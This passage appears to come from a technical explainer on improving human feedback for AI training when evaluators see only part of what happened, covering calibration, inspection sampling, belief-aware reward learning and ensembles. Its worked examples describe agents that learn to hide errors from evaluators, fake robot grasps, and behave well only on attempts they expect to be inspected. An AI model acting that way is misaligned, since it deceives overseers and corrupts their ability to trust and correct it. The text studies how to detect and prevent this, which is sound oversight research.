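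Developers can also plant bugs and reward a critic for finding them, not just for sounding convincing. In automatic tests, McAleese and colleagues found that critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. But contractors can only plant bugs they can think of, and these differ from the ones models produce naturally.

The objection applies less directly to the book project, where a fixed program divided the text and couldn't learn to exploit the evaluators. A trained model might divide a task better, but it could also learn to exploit them. If it were rewarded whenever each part passed, the reward would encourage it to give the flight to one evaluator and the train to another. Rewarding it for the quality of the finished trip would remove that incentive, if someone can judge the trip.

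Neither critique study trained a new model on the assisted judgements to see whether it behaved better. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better models, but warn that a critic may introduce consistent biases of its own. For example, if the critic wrongly objected to every program that used an unfamiliar library, all the evaluators would see the same objection and could make the same mistake.

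## Calibrating judgements for what the evaluator could not see

Side views, later ratings and critiques all give evaluators more information. Where that costs too much, developers can try to correct the judgements for what was missing. This often goes by the name of calibration, but the word has several meanings:

- Evaluators have calibrated confidence if they are right about 80% of the time when they claim to be 80% sure.
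- A reward model has calibrated scores if people choose an answer about 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%.
- Evaluators have calibrated beliefs about hidden behaviour if, for example, they think that a fifth of empty logs conceal a failure and a fifth of them do.

Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the others. In the invented grasping example, evaluators preferred the false grasp to a near miss 80% of the time. A reward model that predicts this 80% rate is perfectly calibrated to the evaluators' choices, but it still gives the false grasp a higher reward than the near miss.

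### Paying evaluators for honest confidence

Evaluators have little reason to state their real confidence unless honesty pays. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probabilities that gives people their best expected result when they state what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $x$ and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it was false). Lower scores are better. Someone who really believes the probability is $b$ can expect a score of

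$$b(1-x)^2 + (1-b)x^2 = (x-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$, so they do best by stating $x = b$, which makes the first term zero.

The study by Wen and colleagues of people checking a language model's answers used a different rule. Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that an output was correct, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For programs, the payment depended on how sure they claimed to be of their verdict:

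| Claimed confidence in the verdict | Payment if right | Payment if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | \$9 | \$1 |
| 75% | \$4 | \$2 |
| 50% (unsure) | \$2 | \$2 |

Evaluators always maximize their expected payment by claiming certainty. One who is only guessing can expect \$5 for claiming certainty and \$2 for admitting doubt, while one who is 75% sure can expect \$7 for claiming certainty and \$3.50 for being honest. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule, because they wanted to discourage people from answering 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as true probabilities. In the reading task, the payment depended only on the verdict, so evaluators earned nothing extra for thinking about their confidence.

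This affects how to read the study's finding that evaluators more often accepted wrong outputs with high confidence after RLHF. The payments were the same before and after RLHF, so they can't easily explain the change, but they make it hard to know how sure the evaluators were. The approval and error rates are less affected because they depend only on which side of 50% an evaluator's answer fell.

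A proper rule with the same range could pay \$9 minus \$8 times the Brier score. Someone who is 75% sure could expect \$7.50 for saying so and \$7 for claiming to be 100% or 50% sure. The difference is only 50 cents, so developers would probably also have to explain to evaluators that honesty pays best.

An evaluator can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell real successes from false ones. Suppose that 60% of the clips in which a robot's hand overlaps the ball show a real grasp, and an evaluator gives each of these clips a 60% chance of being real. The evaluator's average Brier score is 0.24, while someone with a side view could get close to 0. Developers also have to find out the right answer before they can score anyone, so they can pay evaluators by score only for a sample of clips they have checked. And the 60% estimate will be too high once training makes false grasps more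 common.

### Why the right amount of suspicion keeps changing

In the software example, normal logging was worth 2 and hiding errors was worth 1.5, but evaluators who thought an empty log had a probability $p = 0.2$ of hiding a failure valued hiding at 2.3. Once the agent always hides its errors, the correct $p$ is 1, and evaluators who use it value hiding correctly at 1.5. Developers could therefore keep evaluators informed about what the agent currently does, but even evaluators with the correct $p$ can train the agent badly.

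Suppose the agent has mostly gone back to normal logging, but still skips the job in 2% of attempts and hides errors in 1%. Half of all installations fail, so 0.5% of attempts end in a hidden failure and 2% in a skipped job. This means one in five empty logs comes from a hidden failure. The correct $p$ is therefore 0.2 again, and at that value hiding errors looks better than normal logging, so training pushes the agent back towards hiding them.

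This is compatible with the proof by Lang and colleagues that evaluators who know the agent's policy and reason perfectly about it get its average value right. At $p = 0.2$, the evaluators value every empty log at −0.4, which is 1.6 too high for each hidden failure and 0.4 too low for each skipped job. There are four skipped jobs for every hidden failure, so the errors cancel out. But training compares individual attempts, where hidden failures still look better than they are.

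### Fully inspecting a random sample

Developers can also have evaluators inspect some attempts completely. Suppose evaluators give numerical scores instead of choosing between attempts, and that they fully inspect a random fraction $f$ of them. At $p = 0.2$, the policy of hiding errors then receives an average score of

$$(1-f) \times 2.3 + f \times 1.5 = 2.3 - 0.8f$$

This is below 2, the score for normal logging, when $f$ is more than 37.5%. For other beliefs $p$ below 0.5, the required fraction is $(0.5-p)/(1-p)$. Completely trusting evaluators ($p = 0$) would have to inspect half of the attempts, and evaluators with $p = 0.4$ would have to inspect a sixth.

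The calculation assumes that inspections always reveal what happened and that the agent can't tell which attempts evaluators will inspect. An agent that could tell would log normally on those attempts and hide errors on the others. The calculation also assumes that evaluators give numerical scores, which can simply be averaged. If they instead chose between a hidden failure and a visible one, they would have to inspect about 39% of the comparisons.

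Inspecting more than a third of all attempts would take a lot of work, but evaluators can inspect only empty logs, because the other logs already show how the installation went. An agent that always hides its errors leaves an empty log half the time, so inspecting 37.5% of those logs means inspecting about 19% of its attempts. As with the automated monitor, a penalty for each hidden failure discovered can make up for rare inspections, but if evaluators inspected 5% of attempts, the penalty would have to be more than 10.4. With a penalty that large, an inspector who mistook a skipped job for a hidden failure would do a lot of damage.

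Another option is to train only on the inspected cases. Suppose individual inspectors' scores for a hidden failure vary around the true value of −2 with a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 such scores is typically off by about 0.2, while the average from uninformed evaluators is off by about 1.6, however many scores the developer collects. Full inspection gives fewer but better judgements, and the best balance depends on the costs of each kind. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mix of expensive judgements based on full observation and cheap ones based on partial observation, and cite Mallen and Belrose's *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) on this question.

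### Working backwards from what evaluators believed

Lang and colleagues also consider correcting judgements made from logs. Belief-aware reward learning assumes that an evaluator who judges a log is judging what they think might have happened, and it searches for values of those possible events that would explain the judgement.

If the software knows that evaluators had $p = 0.2$ when they valued an empty log at −0.4, for example, it knows that

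$$0.2 \times \text{value of a hidden failure} + 0.8 \times \text{value of a skipped job} = -0.4$$

The true values, −2 and 0, fit this equation, but so do 2 and −1, and an agent trained on the second pair would hide its errors. More judgements of empty logs wouldn't help, because they would all produce the same equation.

In general, let $G$ be the list of true values for every possible course of events, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be the table of probabilities that evaluators give to each course of events after seeing each log. With enough comparisons, the software can work out $\mathbf{B}G$, the apparent value of every log, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. It can't distinguish $G$ from $G + G'$ if $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, because adding $G'$ then leaves the apparent value of every log unchanged. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. They count only changes that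 can come from adding up rewards for individual states of the computer, and sometimes there are none.

Their NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a log that goes silent after Python is installed could mean either that NumPy was installed quietly or that the agent stopped. The software can work out the value of stopping from other logs that show exactly what happened. Suppose, with invented values, that doing nothing is worth 0, a failed attempt to install NumPy without Python is worth −1, and installing Python and then failing to install NumPy is worth 0. Installing Python and then stopping must then be worth 1. If evaluators are 90% sure that silence means success and value the silent log at 5.5, a quiet installation of both packages must be worth 6, since 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

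The CUDA example stays ambiguous even with an exact model of the evaluators' beliefs. A successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the judgements reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward that gives a huge bonus for success with errors hidden, and a matching penalty for success with normal logging, fits the evaluators' choices perfectly. The developer has to rule out this reward with an added assumption, for example that a working installation is worth the same either way.

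### How accurate the model of beliefs has to be

Developers will never know people's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors do limited harm as long as there is no ambiguity. If the assumed beliefs differ from the real ones by at most a small amount $\rho$, the error in the inferred values is at most

$$\rho \times \|G\| \times Q$$

where $\|G\|$ is the overall size of the true values and $Q$ is a number that depends on the beliefs. $Q$ can be very large if the example is close to being ambiguous.

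The empty log illustrates both the result and the problem with $Q$. Suppose the developer knows that a skipped job is worth 0, which removes the ambiguity. Dividing the evaluators' value for the log, −0.4, by the probability they assign to a hidden failure, 0.2, gives the correct value of −2 for such a failure. A developer who estimated that probability at 0.22 would get −1.82, which is close enough. Any estimate below 0.4 would still make hidden failures look worse than visible ones, which are worth −1. But if evaluators are nearly certain that an empty log doesn't hide a failure, with $p = 0.02$, they value it at −0.04. A developer who overestimates $p$ by the same two percentage points, at 0.04, would get −1, half the true penalty.

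Lang and colleagues tried the method in four versions of their examples, using a simulated evaluator. In each version, ordinary RLHF learned the wrong policy.

| Task and chance of success | What the evaluator believes when the log is silent | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% chance of a hidden error | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% chance of a hidden error | Installs with normal logging | Skips the installation (best) |
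| NumPy, 50% | 90% chance of a quiet success | Skips the installation | Installs with default logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% chance of a quiet success | Installs with verbose logging | Installs with default logging (best) |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four cases, but Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, because their theory predicts that the judgements leave that case ambiguous. The two NumPy results match the theory. Even these show only that the method works when the software has a complete and correct table of the evaluator's beliefs, which no developer will have for real people. Where ambiguity remains, the method can also lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, and Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some rewards that fit the judgements do this.

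### Beliefs about a few important features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré make the more realistic assumption that evaluators think about a few features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball. The value of an attempt is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. The evaluator applies the same weights to the features they believe are present, and the software tries to recover those weights.

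Lang and Forré use the robot hand to explain why this might help. Suppose evaluators praise a clip of the hand in front of the ball, believing that it has grasped the ball. If the software has data on that belief, it can credit the praise to grasping. The agent would then receive a high reward for real grasps and nothing extra for hovering in front of the ball. This requires data on both what the evaluators believed and where the hand really was.

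Evaluators don't have to notice a problem every time for their scores to be corrected. In one of the paper's examples, people judge code that may contain a security vulnerability, but they never notice one. Their scores therefore contain no information about vulnerabilities, and a reward that favours vulnerable code fits the scores as well as one that penalises it. Lang and Forré then add a program whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice. Suppose, using invented scores, that this program gets −3, while one whose vulnerability the evaluator missed gets 2, the usual score for valid code. The software can use the difference, −5, as the value of a vulnerability and lower the second program's score to −3 as well.

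The general condition is that every combination of features that can occur must be obtainable by adding and subtracting the combinations that evaluators believe they have seen. In particular, evaluators must notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, because code with a type of vulnerability that nobody ever recognises would still earn full marks.

Developers don't know which features people use to make judgements, but Lang and Forré show that a richer set can replace them if it can express every judgement the real features could produce and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The second condition is harder for a richer set to meet because it has more weights to determine.

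Lang and Forré propose taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model, because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple patterns there. To represent what evaluators believe, a developer could give the model only what the evaluators saw, ask it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model told to think like a person may write what a person would write while its internal activity still represents what is actually true. Even when it is given only what the evaluator saw, it might reach a different conclusion, for example by detecting that the robot's fingers look slightly too thick to be touching the ball.

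### When the learning software cannot see everything

In the model used by Lang and colleagues, the agent sees everything and the evaluator sees only a log. More recently, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study learning software that can't see the true situation, such as a user's goals or mood, and has to infer it from text and clicks. The software updates its estimate after each observation, using a model of the situation that it also had to learn.

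The main result separates three sources of error in the learned reward. The first is the limited number of human comparisons, and this error shrinks as people make more of them. The second is error in the learned model of the situation, which more comparisons don't remove. This resembles the problem of biased evaluators, except that the software's model is wrong rather than the evaluators' beliefs. The third is a technical adjustment that keeps the calculation stable.

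Errors in the software's estimate can also build up, because each update starts from the previous estimate and uses the same faulty model. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the build-up stays limited if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here $\kappa_P$ measures how independent the next situation is of the current one, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how similar the observations from different situations are. Both run from 0 to 1. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, for example, the expected error is at most five times the single-step error bound. If the observations are very informative, so that $\kappa_\Phi$ is near 0, $\kappa_P$ has to be above about 0.75, which means that each situation must be largely independent of the one before it.

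That is a demanding condition. In the software example, a failed installation stays failed until someone repairs it, so $\kappa_P$ would be 0 and the guarantee wouldn't apply. Errors might still stay small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But even a perfect estimate of the situation wouldn't correct the judgements of evaluators who had been fooled.

None of these researchers tested their methods on people. Lang and colleagues used a simulated evaluator, Lang and Forré offer only theory, and Zolnouri and Cayci used synthetic data. In a first test, evaluators could watch clips of real and false grasps, rate each one, and state the probability that the robot was holding the ball. Researchers would pay them based on the Brier score of those probabilities. Software could use the answers to separate the value of a grasp from the value of a miss, and the researchers could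 check the resulting rewards against a side view. But asking for probabilities might make people look more carefully, and the approach would work only for tricks that the researchers already knew to ask about.

### Adjusting the reward model's scores

Calibrating a reward model against people's choices is much easier. Suppose the model predicts that people will choose one of two answers 95% of the time, but they choose it only 80% of the time. The model scores that answer 2.94 higher than the other, and the gap should be 1.39. If the model is similarly overconfident elsewhere, dividing all its scores by about 2.1 will fix its predictions.

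Dividing the scores by two doesn't change which answers score highest. In training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, it has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The agent changes in the same direction, but less, so it will still learn false grasps if the reward model scores them higher.

A developer can correct for length by estimating how much the score rises with each extra 100 words and subtracting that amount, which changes the ranking of answers. This helps if the reward model has exaggerated a weak human preference for longer answers, but it can't restore information that the model never learned. If a reward model has learned to score length alone, as in the earlier example where every correct answer was 200 words longer, subtracting the effect of length leaves every answer with the same score.

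When people actually prefer longer answers, removing the effect of length makes the reward model worse at predicting their choices. A developer might still remove it, believing that people mistake length for quality, but would then need evidence about quality other than those choices.

### Why several reward models can agree and be wrong

Another approach is to lower the reward when the reward model's prediction is uncertain. A rough measure of that uncertainty is how much the scores vary across an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 1.9, 2, 2, 2 and 2.1, and another answer scores of 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5. The second answer has the higher average, 2.6 against 2. But subtracting one standard deviation from each average reduces the second answer's reward to about 0.7 and the first's to about 1.9. The agent then has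 less incentive to seek out unfamiliar behaviour that one or two models happen to overrate.

Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble in their 2017 experiments. They averaged the models' scores and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most, though choosing clips this way made the results worse on some tasks. Disagreement reasonably suggests that the models need more data, but it does not reliably show that the data is wrong.

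Suppose each reward model in an ensemble is trained on its own random sample of 1,000 comparisons between a false grasp and a near miss, all filmed from the same camera angle. People prefer the false grasp 80% of the time, so each model gives it a reward lead of about 1.39. Because the samples differ, the leads vary with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Subtracting three standard deviations still leaves the false grasp ahead by 1.15. With 100,000 comparisons per model, the standard deviation would fall to 0.008, and the models would all wrongly favor the false grasp by almost the same amount.

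If evaluators who also saw the side view preferred the false grasp only 10% of the time, the correct lead would be about −2.2. The models are wrong by about 3.6, roughly 45 times the variation between models trained on 1,000 comparisons each. Different random starting settings, or even different kinds of model, would make little difference if all the models learned the labels well.

An ensemble could detect this error if its members learned from different views. A model trained on judgements from the front camera would give the false grasp a lead of 1.39, while one trained on judgements that included the side view would put it 2.2 behind. Developers could use that disagreement to choose which clips to inspect in full. They would still need to inspect some clips at random, because a trick that fools people from both angles would produce no disagreement.
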